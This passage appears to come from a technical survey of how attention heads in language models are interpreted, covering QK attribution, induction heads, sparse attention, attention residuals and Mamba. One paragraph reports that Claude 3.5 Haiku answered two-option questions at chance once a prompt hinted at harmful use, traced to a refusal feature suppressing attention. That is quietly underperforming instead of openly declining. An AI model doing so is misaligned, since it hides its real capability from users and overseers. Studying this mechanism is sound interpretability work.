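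The terms add up exactly to the score, but the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at the other positions too. The table shows invented scores for a head attending from the second "Aunt" to just two possible positions.

| Key-side component | Added to the score of "Sally" | Added to the score of "visiting" |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 | 0 |
| Any name | 1 | 0 |
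| Bias | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

The head puts 95% of its weight on "Sally". The bias is the largest term in the attention score for that position, but removing it from both positions would leave the weight at 95%. Removing the aunt-or-uncle term would reduce the weight to 73%. The top term in a ranked list for one position can therefore be irrelevant to the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain how positions compete for attention. They could inspect the terms at the other positions by hand, but had no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

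Position is another complication because many models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its place in the text, so the score also depends on the distance between them. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for heads without this rotation and expect it to extend to heads that use it.

Other methods of dividing up the score don't need a dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents one that also measures how much of the score it leaves unexplained.

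### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading for each edge in the graph, which is the part of the edge that one head carries. For a feature $s$ at position $i$ and a feature $r$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

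$$L_h = a_s\, a_r\; \alpha^{h}_{ti}\; v_r^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s,$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ its direction. The attention weight is one factor in this product. A head with a large weight has a loading of zero if its OV circuit does not turn feature $s$ into anything that points along feature $r$.

The formula works only for features in adjacent layers. In the original graphs, an edge could span many layers, and information could pass through a different head in each one. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream, which gives 33 choices per layer and about 1.5 quadrillion possible paths over ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so ten layers require 320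 head loadings.

Checkpointing loses an advantage of the original transcoders, which made the effect of one feature on another linear even through the MLPs. With sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, effects through an MLP are only approximated by gradients, and the approximation may hold for one prompt but not for a slightly different one. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the two alternatives they tried left larger errors.

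### Why the model looks at "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues looked in Claude 3.5 Haiku for both steps of induction, the one performed by the previous-token head and the one performed by the induction head. They started from the edges that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and found that a small set of heads accounted for them. Two kinds of interaction raised these heads' attention scores, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. The heads therefore attended to a category of name, whereas the basic mechanism would attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

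Kamath and colleagues then examined how "Sally" came to have a feature for an aunt's name. Most edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". The heads carrying these edges attended to the previous token mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side matched a "title before a name" feature on the key side. The content of the tokens therefore contributed to the attention pattern, even though the pattern on this phrase looks like that of a head that always attends one token back. The analysis left out positional information, so it does not show how much the distance of one token also mattered.

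To test the first result, the researchers steered the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", scaling its activation up or down only in the keys of selected heads. The values stayed the same, so these heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. With the feature removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature affects the prediction by directing attention, which ablating a whole head could not have shown.

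The effect required steering about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspected that unsteered heads in later layers compensated by attending to "Sally" when the steered ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of the unsteered heads, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. Many of the heads in the larger set may therefore matter only as substitutes for other heads.

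A single pair of features rarely accounts for an attention score. When Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt after the second "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". The "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides also interacted. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, were weak. If the head compared the positions along only one direction, each term would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature, so two strong matches would imply at least one strong cross term. The weak cross terms therefore mean that the head makes at least two separate comparisons and adds the results into one score.

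Kamath and colleagues also studied the prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est", French for "The opposite of 'small' is", which the model completes with "grand" ("big"). The earlier graph showed features for smallness leading to features for largeness but did not explain the reversal. Using head loadings, the researchers traced the reversal to a limited group of heads, and found that "opposite" features on the query side helped direct those heads' attention. When they suppressed those features, the model predicted words close in meaning to "small", such as "faible".

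### Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question

The second prompt that the original graphs failed to explain asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" shows an edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, but it doesn't show how the model chose 1945.

QK attribution pointed to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option. The heads that carried "B" forward attended to this feature in any context because it interacted with the query-side bias. They attended to it more strongly when a query-side feature indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to option A or option C, and the results supported this explanation.

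This leaves the question of how the model identifies the correct answer. The "correct answer" feature seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the computation further because error terms hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

There is also evidence that such a feature cannot be the general explanation. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that, under the causal mask, a model cannot mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options. Yet some Llama models answer such prompts well. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6% of a set of science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In the three combinations of model and question type that the post examines, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer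 for both prompt orders, and the top heads ranked the same.

The result shows that these Llama models do not need a "correct answer" feature on the options, but they may still use one, since different feature pairs can make the same head attend to the same option. A list of heads cannot distinguish these cases, and the post does not decompose the heads' scores. Another possibility is that models handle the content of an answer separately from its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) treats multiple choice as a two-stage computation of this kind.

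Feature pairs can also reduce attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When a preceding statement suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was right. But the heads that normally select the correct option now gave the two options similar attention. A refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with features for harmful content on the key side. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

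Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. On the key side, reducing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer, although increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature, so the known features may account for only part of the effect.

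### Heads that check whether a statement is true

Given the statement that a banana is yellow and asked for yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", but it answers "No" if the colour is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the colour of a banana and comparing it with the colour in the prompt, as they had expected.

In both graphs, features on "banana" led to a feature at the colour word, which indicated a plausible property in the yellow prompt and a contradiction in the red one. The inputs didn't clearly explain this difference, but the head loadings showed that different heads carried the edges in the two graphs. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Yellow and banana together raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana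 did the reverse.

Whether the colour matches the fruit determines which of these heads attends to "banana". A concordance head attends to the word if they match and writes a signal that the statement is plausible, while a discordance head attends to it if they clash and writes a signal that something is wrong. A plot of attention averaged over heads would show a link between the colour and "banana" in both cases, hiding whether they matched.

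Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because a statement has to pass several checks to count as true, and failing any one of them makes it false.

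The same heads also seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers spaced five apart was active at "23" and matched the "5". With "18+6=23", the same interaction favoured the discordance heads. As in the banana example, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

### One head across many texts

A graph for one prompt shows what a head does on that prompt, but the head may do something else on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that shows a head's attention across a large sample of ordinary text and breaks down the head's scores and outputs into features. A public version covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models by June 2026, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

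Luger and colleagues studied several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting with induction heads, which they identified by an induction score measured on ordinary text. Heads in early layers mostly copied after exact matches, but some in middle layers matched words that were only related. One attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". This was not ordinary induction, because "gleam" had not occurred before.

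The largest interaction, which explained the match, was between a query-side feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break to the output, as in any induction head, so this head differed only in its QK circuit. Similar heads matched translations, opposites, kinship terms and items in the same place in two lists. The induction score misses such matches because it counts only repeated tokens.

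Two other projects have similar findings. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from learned pairs of query and key features, and found pairs that performed induction on surnames or on words for directions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish copying text one token at a time from copying whole words.

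### Heads with several behaviours

One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. HeadVis showed that the head also attends between the pieces of years and long words that the tokenizer splits, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776 and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Luger and colleagues tested whether the three behaviours were distinct or were one behaviour that only looked different to a reader. They took the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most, and projected them onto the few directions in which they varied most. All three sets of vectors separated into clusters, one for each behaviour. They treat this as a strong hint but not a proof, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that determine attention.

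The examples did not reveal the full rule, even for a behaviour as simple as joining the two pieces of a year. The feature pairs suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had indicated this limit.

Many heads seem to have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates, from a qualitative study of every head in GPT-2 small, that at least 90% of them do.

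The head that selects multiple-choice answers is a less certain case. None of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It also attended to the relevant label in sentiment classification and helped track speakers in a dialogue. These tasks used different features but followed the same template. The key side marked some content as relevant, the query side indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it.

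Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for features that ended up close to it. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content, although these features were nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream. The head therefore treats them as similar, which suggests one general behaviour. They favour this reading, but they examined only a handful of examples and could not state the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest. If the reading is right, the Llama result on question order is less surprising, because a general selection head could respond to different marks of relevance in the two kinds of prompt.

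### A head that avoids members of the same set

At first sight, the attention patterns of another middle-layer head misleadingly suggested that it linked related things, because it attended mostly between places, people and teams. But from "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", which followed a list of countries, it attended to Zambia.

Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Picking a city at random would find the foreign one 20% of the time.

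The head's queries and keys show how this happens. With averages subtracted, the query for a country and the keys for its own cities pointed in partly opposite directions, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47. For cities elsewhere, the mean was 0.01, or essentially no relation. A country and its cities had a similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, so the head's matrices reverse the relation.

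The head therefore singles out the foreign city by suppressing the other four. Suppose each of the country's own cities gets a score of −2 and the foreign city gets 0. If we ignore all other words, the foreign city receives 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%. An analysis of the foreign city's score would find nothing to explain its bright cell, because the cell is bright only because the other four cities have low scores.

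This mechanism also helped explain an attention edge that looked like noise. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest feature pair combined an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on the key side. The text had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attended from "a" to that name and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads.

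Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Most countries drew more attention to "a" than Zambia did, as the mechanism predicts, but the median was far below the weight for Ivory Coast, so something else about Ivory Coast also contributed. The evidence for the earlier head's role comes from its attention pattern and its weights. Removing its output would test that role more directly.

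Luger and colleagues could not explain many of this head's other examples with this mechanism, and they regard it as only part of what the head does with places.

### Tracing through the softmax

QK attribution explains only the attention score, so other researchers have tried to include the competition between positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a method that scores every pair of features in a dictionary and applies the softmax across all the key features. This shows which features a head would favour if all of them competed. In a real text, the competitors are positions, each with its own mixture of features, so the result describes the head's general tendency, not its behaviour on a given prompt.

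Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with real prompts. Their method, ACC++, uses no feature dictionary. It splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, so that the score, leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt d$, becomes

$$s_{ti} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_t \cdot p_k)(q_k \cdot x_i).$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the query-side and key-side directions of pair $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. The method then traces one attention weight in three steps.

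1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, and projects each output onto each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, taking into account its effect on the scores of all competing positions.
3. It removes the signals with the largest contributions, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

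Repeating this for each earlier head in the trace produces a circuit. Franco and colleagues compared the results with those of their earlier method, ACC, which worked on scores before the softmax. The table gives the average circuit sizes for indirect object identification.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
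| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller circuits still account for the attention weights by the method's own criterion. This suggests that many components in the older traces affected a score without affecting where the head attended. But the new method also defines signals more narrowly, so the reduction in circuit size is not due entirely to the softmax.

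Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test separates meaningful signals from noise, but a description can pass it and still be incomplete.

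The traces revealed differences that a list of heads would miss. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for indirect object identification depended on the order of the two names, while in Pythia it depended more on the wording of the prompt. Heads received different signals in different groups of prompts, so a head can attend to the right name in two sentences for different reasons. Across four languages, the models reused many components but often sent language-specific signals between those components.

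### Functions spread over several heads

All these methods explain the attention of one head at a time, which may be the wrong unit. A single behaviour could be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. Suppose one head attends to names and places and writes the same vector for both, while another attends only to places and writes the opposite vector. The two outputs cancel for places, so the combined output depends only on names, even though neither head attends only to names.

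Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model. They trained 100,000 features to replace an attention layer, and each feature moved information using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

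They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The unrestricted features also have more freedom, so we would expect some advantage even without superposition. The spreading may also extend across layers. A dictionary trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries to reach the same error. A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of a behaviour in a real language model that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

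An attention head can have several behaviours without superposition, because it writes along many directions and can use separate ones for years and for line breaks. An MLP neuron writes along one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues had not determined whether the line-width head uses separate directions or shares its behaviours with other heads.

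One response is to replace heads with smaller units. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that does this for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs include learned attention units alongside MLP features, and the tool lists the feature pairs that directed each unit's attention. Each unit writes along a single direction, which makes its output easy to label. But copying requires a direction for every kind of content a head might copy, so one induction head can become many units. Luger and colleagues suspect that this kind of behaviour would be easier to understand as a whole.

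## Models trained to make their routing easier to read

Some researchers change a model's design or training to make its weights easier to interpret. One new design computes weights that describe routing between layers. Other projects keep ordinary attention but train the model to use far fewer edges, or to keep its attention within chosen parts of the text. In each case, the weights help explain a prediction only if they reflect what the output depends on.

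### Attention over layers

In a standard transformer, the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, replaces this sum with a weighted average. Counting each attention block and each MLP as a layer, the input to layer $\ell$ at one position is

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp\!\big(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

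Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $w_\ell$ is a query that the model learns for layer $\ell$. The query is the same for every input, but the weights vary with the text because the vectors $v_i$ do. These depth weights control what a layer receives from earlier layers at the same position. Ordinary attention heads still move information between positions.

Depth weights are simpler than a head's attention weights because there is no OV circuit, so each source adds $v_i$ itself, scaled by its weight. But the formula normalizes the vectors only when computing the scores, so at equal weight, a vector ten times as long contributes ten times as much. As in ordinary heads, a source's weight can therefore differ from its contribution.

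Large models use a block version that takes fewer resources. It adds up the layer outputs within each block and computes weights over the blocks. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) presents a variant whose weights apply to the change each layer makes instead of to accumulated states. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing what it applies to.

Chen and colleagues found that the block version of attention residuals matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists attention residuals among the components of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

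Chen and colleagues plotted the average depth weights of a model with 16 attention blocks and 16 MLPs. Each layer put the most weight on the layer just before it, and they took this as a sign that nearby layers remain "the primary information pathway". They did not test this by removing sources from the trained model, and another of their experiments gives reason to doubt it. A model that could use only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs had a loss of 1.764, compared with 1.737 for the full version and 1.766 for a standard transformer. Nearly all the improvement over the standard transformer disappeared without the distant layers, although those layers get little weight on average.

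### Testing the depth weights

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether depth weights show what a model relies on by comparing two models with 0.6 billion parameters each. The first used the block version of attention residuals throughout its training. The second was trained with the standard sum and then loaded into the code for attention residuals so that it also produced depth weights. Both models answered 200 prompts that listed two to four names, each with a value such as a colour, and then asked for the value of one name. Choosing from four options, the first model was right 54% of the time and the second 56%.

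The wrapped model's weights contain no information about the text. The code sets every query to zero and adds a constant of 3 to the score of the current block, so with $S$ sources that block gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{3}}{S-1+e^{3}}.$$

The weight is 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight, and it averages 0.840 over the network, exactly what Javadov measured. A plot of these weights would only reproduce the preset schedule, although it would look like a finding about the model.

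In the model trained with attention residuals, the weights did depend on the text. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The table compares this drop with each group's average weight, separately for the inputs to attention blocks and to MLPs.

| Source | Weight, attention inputs | Cost of removal | Weight, MLP inputs | Cost of removal |
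|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The current block has by far the largest weight in the MLP inputs, but removing it makes the right answer only about 3.5 times less likely. Removing the embedding, which has a weight of 0.228, makes the right answer about 590 times less likely. The most recent completed block gets 9% to 10% of the weight in the attention and MLP inputs, and removing it from either has almost no effect.

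Rescaling the remaining weights is less of a problem here than in attention knockout. In Chen and colleagues' design, a normalization step follows the weighted average, so multiplying all the remaining sources by the same factor makes almost no difference to the layer.

Averaging may exaggerate the mismatch, however. Almost all of the embedding's effect comes from the first nine of the 28 transformer layers, while the weight of 0.228 is an average over all 28. In the first four layers, the embedding is one of only two sources, so its weight there could be much higher. Weights and effects might match more closely if compared layer by layer.

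This can't explain a similar mismatch in the wrapped model. There, the current block has the same weight in the attention and MLP inputs of every layer, but performance worsens by 2.64 when it is removed from the attention inputs and by 8.82 when it is removed from the MLP inputs. The effect of removing a block therefore depends on what each layer does with its input as well as on the block's weight.

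The evidence comes from one simple task and one model of each kind, and Kimi K3 is more than 4,000 times as large as those models. A source that seems to have no effect may also carry information that other sources can supply instead. The experiment still shows that routing weights don't necessarily measure importance just because they are built into a model and trained with it.

### Training a model to use fewer edges

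If most attention edges carry nothing useful, a model might learn to do without them, leaving fewer to interpret. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), an early test in text classifiers, reports that sparse weights might help identify influential hidden states but did not single out a small set of influential input words. This may be because the encoder mixes information from different words into each hidden state.

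Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied sparsity to every attention layer of a trained language model. They gave each attention edge a gate that is either open or closed:

$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} A_{ti}\,\alpha_{ti}\,W_O W_V x_i, \qquad P(A_{ti}=1) = \sigma(q_t \cdot k_i).$$

Further training then minimized the expected number of open gates, subject to the model's loss staying below a chosen target. The training procedure automatically increased the pressure to close gates when the loss was below the target and reduced it when the loss rose too far.

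GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target loss was only slightly higher than the original loss, at 3.50 for GPT-2 (up from 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (up from 2.25), which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4%. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so an average head reads from any position, including its own, at no more than about one position in seven.

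Sparsity can make attention plots easier to read, as it did for a small model trained to add two-digit numbers. In the ordinary version, every position attended to many others. In the sparse version, each digit of the answer attended in the first layer to the digits it had to add, and in the second layer to the carried digit only when there was one.

Draye and colleagues also found smaller circuits in the sparse language models. They ranked heads and edges by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the logit difference. The sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads to copy a sequence of letters, compared with 61 for the original. Across the other tasks, including indirect object identification, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

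The sparse model's attribution graphs were also easier to analyse. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original GPT-2. Features for "opposite" helped direct these heads through the keys. Such features also helped direct heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but through the queries.

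### What an open or closed gate means

A closed gate is stronger evidence than a small attention weight, because it guarantees that the attended position delivers nothing through that edge.

A position with a closed gate can still affect the output through its key, because the gate comes after the softmax and the position still takes a share of the attention weights. In the three-position example from the background section, closing the gate on position 1 leaves an output of (0.489, 0.090). If position 1's score then rises from 2 to 3, the output falls to (0.228, 0.042), even though the gate is still closed. A map of open gates therefore shows where content can move, but it can miss positions that change how much of that content arrives.

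A gate after the softmax also allows a head to be switched off without an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell sharply after the first three layers and was about zero from layer 5 onward (numbering layers from 0), while in the original model it stayed high in the later layers. This agrees with the experiments on gated attention.

An open gate, in contrast, doesn't show that the prediction depends on the edge. Training removes edges that the model can do without across its training data, and an edge kept because it helps on other texts may be irrelevant to the prompt at hand. Draye and colleagues still needed activation patching to find the circuit for each task, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as "complete explanations".

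The sparse model is also a poor guide to the original. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. For individual edges, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues did not aim to preserve the original circuits and regard this reorganization as expected. Someone who wants to understand a deployed model would therefore have to deploy the sparse version. It is unclear whether that is practical for the largest models, because the experiments stop at seven billion parameters and mostly use short texts. In a preliminary test with an 8,192-token context, a sparse one-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 0.4% of its edges and retrieved hidden facts as accurately as the ordinary version (91.9% and 91.8%).

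Sparse attention built for speed is much less selective. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 24 layers in which each query can attend to up to 2,048 positions. This limit saves computation on long texts but leaves far too many edges to inspect by hand.

### Shrinking the circuit for one behaviour

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a model to perform one chosen behaviour with a smaller circuit. The circuit's edges connect components, such as a head and a later MLP, rather than token positions. Training runs in rounds of three steps.

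1. The method estimates how much each edge affects the behaviour and cuts the weakest, at first 30% of them. A cut edge carries its value from a prompt with a different answer.
2. It trains a small set of added weights so that the reduced model reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
3. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

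Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without training the added weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the improvement came mostly from changing the model. For indirect object identification, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier research. A standard circuit of similar accuracy had 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

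Smaller circuits allow checks that would otherwise take too long. Senthil Kumar tested every possible subset of edges in 19 of them and found that 11 had no unnecessary edges. Wang and colleagues could only sample subsets of their 26-head circuit.

Condensation selects edges by their estimated effect without relying on attention weights, so it avoids the problem of interpreting them. However, the added training may change how the model solves the task. For this reason, Senthil Kumar describes the circuit for indirect object identification as a sufficient part of the known mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it.

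### The claim that attention becomes the mechanism

In a localist language model, individual units or groups of tokens stand for recognizable concepts. *Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) proposes dividing a text into blocks, such as phrases, and penalizing the model during training for spreading its attention across them. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong enough penalty makes attention concentrate on the relevant blocks. The proof does not establish how much the model's output depends on those attention weights.

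The first experiments, which Diederich (2025) reports in *AILA*, used a two-layer model with 23 million parameters. With the full penalty, the entropy of the attention weights fell from 7.18 to 5.36 bits, so attention was spread over about 3.5 times fewer positions, but perplexity rose from 4.66 to 8.51. A penalty of 0.6 kept perplexity at 4.65 but barely lowered entropy, to 7.14 bits.

*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) limited the rise in perplexity by applying the penalty mainly to the last layers of GPT-2 small. Perplexity was 7.87, compared with 7.57 without the penalty and 9.27 with an equal penalty in every layer. The share of attention that stayed within the blocks rose from 0.119 to 0.194, far below the 0.509 reached with the equal penalty.

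Diederich argues that the attention patterns of such a model are the mechanism itself rather than an approximation made after training, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". The attention weights do take part in the computation, but this is equally true of every transformer and of the classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested. Diederich's conclusion also requires that a weight used in the computation shows what the prediction depends on.

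Javadov's experiment is a counterexample to that step. The depth weights were part of the model's computation throughout its training, and the largest weights still did not have the largest effects. That model had no localist penalty, so the experiment does not show whether such a penalty would make the weights match their effects more closely. Testing this would require removing attention to a block and measuring how the prediction changes, but Diederich measured only perplexity, entropy and agreement with the blocks. Diederich acknowledges that these measures do not directly assess interpretability and proposes asking experts to judge the patterns, which would show whether the patterns are plausible but not whether they are faithful.

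In Diederich's example, GPT-2 read a sentence in which a neural network finds something suspicious in a brain scan and sets off a safety alert. In the last layer, the full stop put 58.4% of its attention on the opening block, "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model based its "final safety decision" mainly on the subject of the sentence. But at the full stop, GPT-2 is predicting the next token, not making a safety decision. The block also contains the first token of the text, where GPT-2's later layers normally have an attention sink. Measuring the weight on "The" separately, along with the length of the vector it delivers, would show how much of the 58.4% is attention to a sink.

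## Mamba: deriving hidden attention matrices from a recurrent model

Some language models produce no attention weights. *Mamba* (2023) introduced the best known of them, a state-space model that processes text from left to right and stores selected information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention requires computation that grows with the square of the length. Researchers can still draw heatmaps for such a model, because its recurrence can be rewritten as a matrix of weights between tokens, although the model itself never computes that matrix.

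### How a selective state-space layer works

A Mamba layer works on many channels, each of which holds one number per position. For one channel, let $x_t$ be the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The layer repeats three operations at every token:

$$h_t = B_t\,x_t + A_t\,h_{t-1} \quad \text{and then} \quad y_t = C_t\,h_t .$$

1. It multiplies the old state by a decay $A_t$, so that the past fades.
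2. It adds the new input, scaled by $B_t$.
3. It multiplies the updated state by $C_t$ to read out the output.

The state consists of $N$ numbers, each with its own decay. Earlier state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every position. Mamba computes them from the text, a mechanism called selection. For each token, the layer calculates a positive step size that sets both the decay and the strength of the input. A large step removes more of the past from the state and adds more of the current token, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the layer effectively skips the token.

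### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, started from an empty state and substituted each step into the next. After two tokens the state is $A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$. In general, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of all inputs up to that position:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i \,\big(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big)\, B_j .$$

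Each entry of this hidden attention matrix is the product of the input strength at $j$, every decay between $j$ and $i$, and the readout at $i$. Suppose a channel's state is a single number and the channel processes three tokens with the following values.

| Token | Input strength $B$ | Decay $A$ | Readout $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The entry from token 3 to token 1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The whole matrix is

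$$\tilde\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & -2 & 0 \\ 0.9 & -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, the recurrence produces states of 3, 0.7 and 2.35, and an output of 4.7 at token 3. The last row of the matrix gives the same result: 0.9 × 3 − 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4.7.

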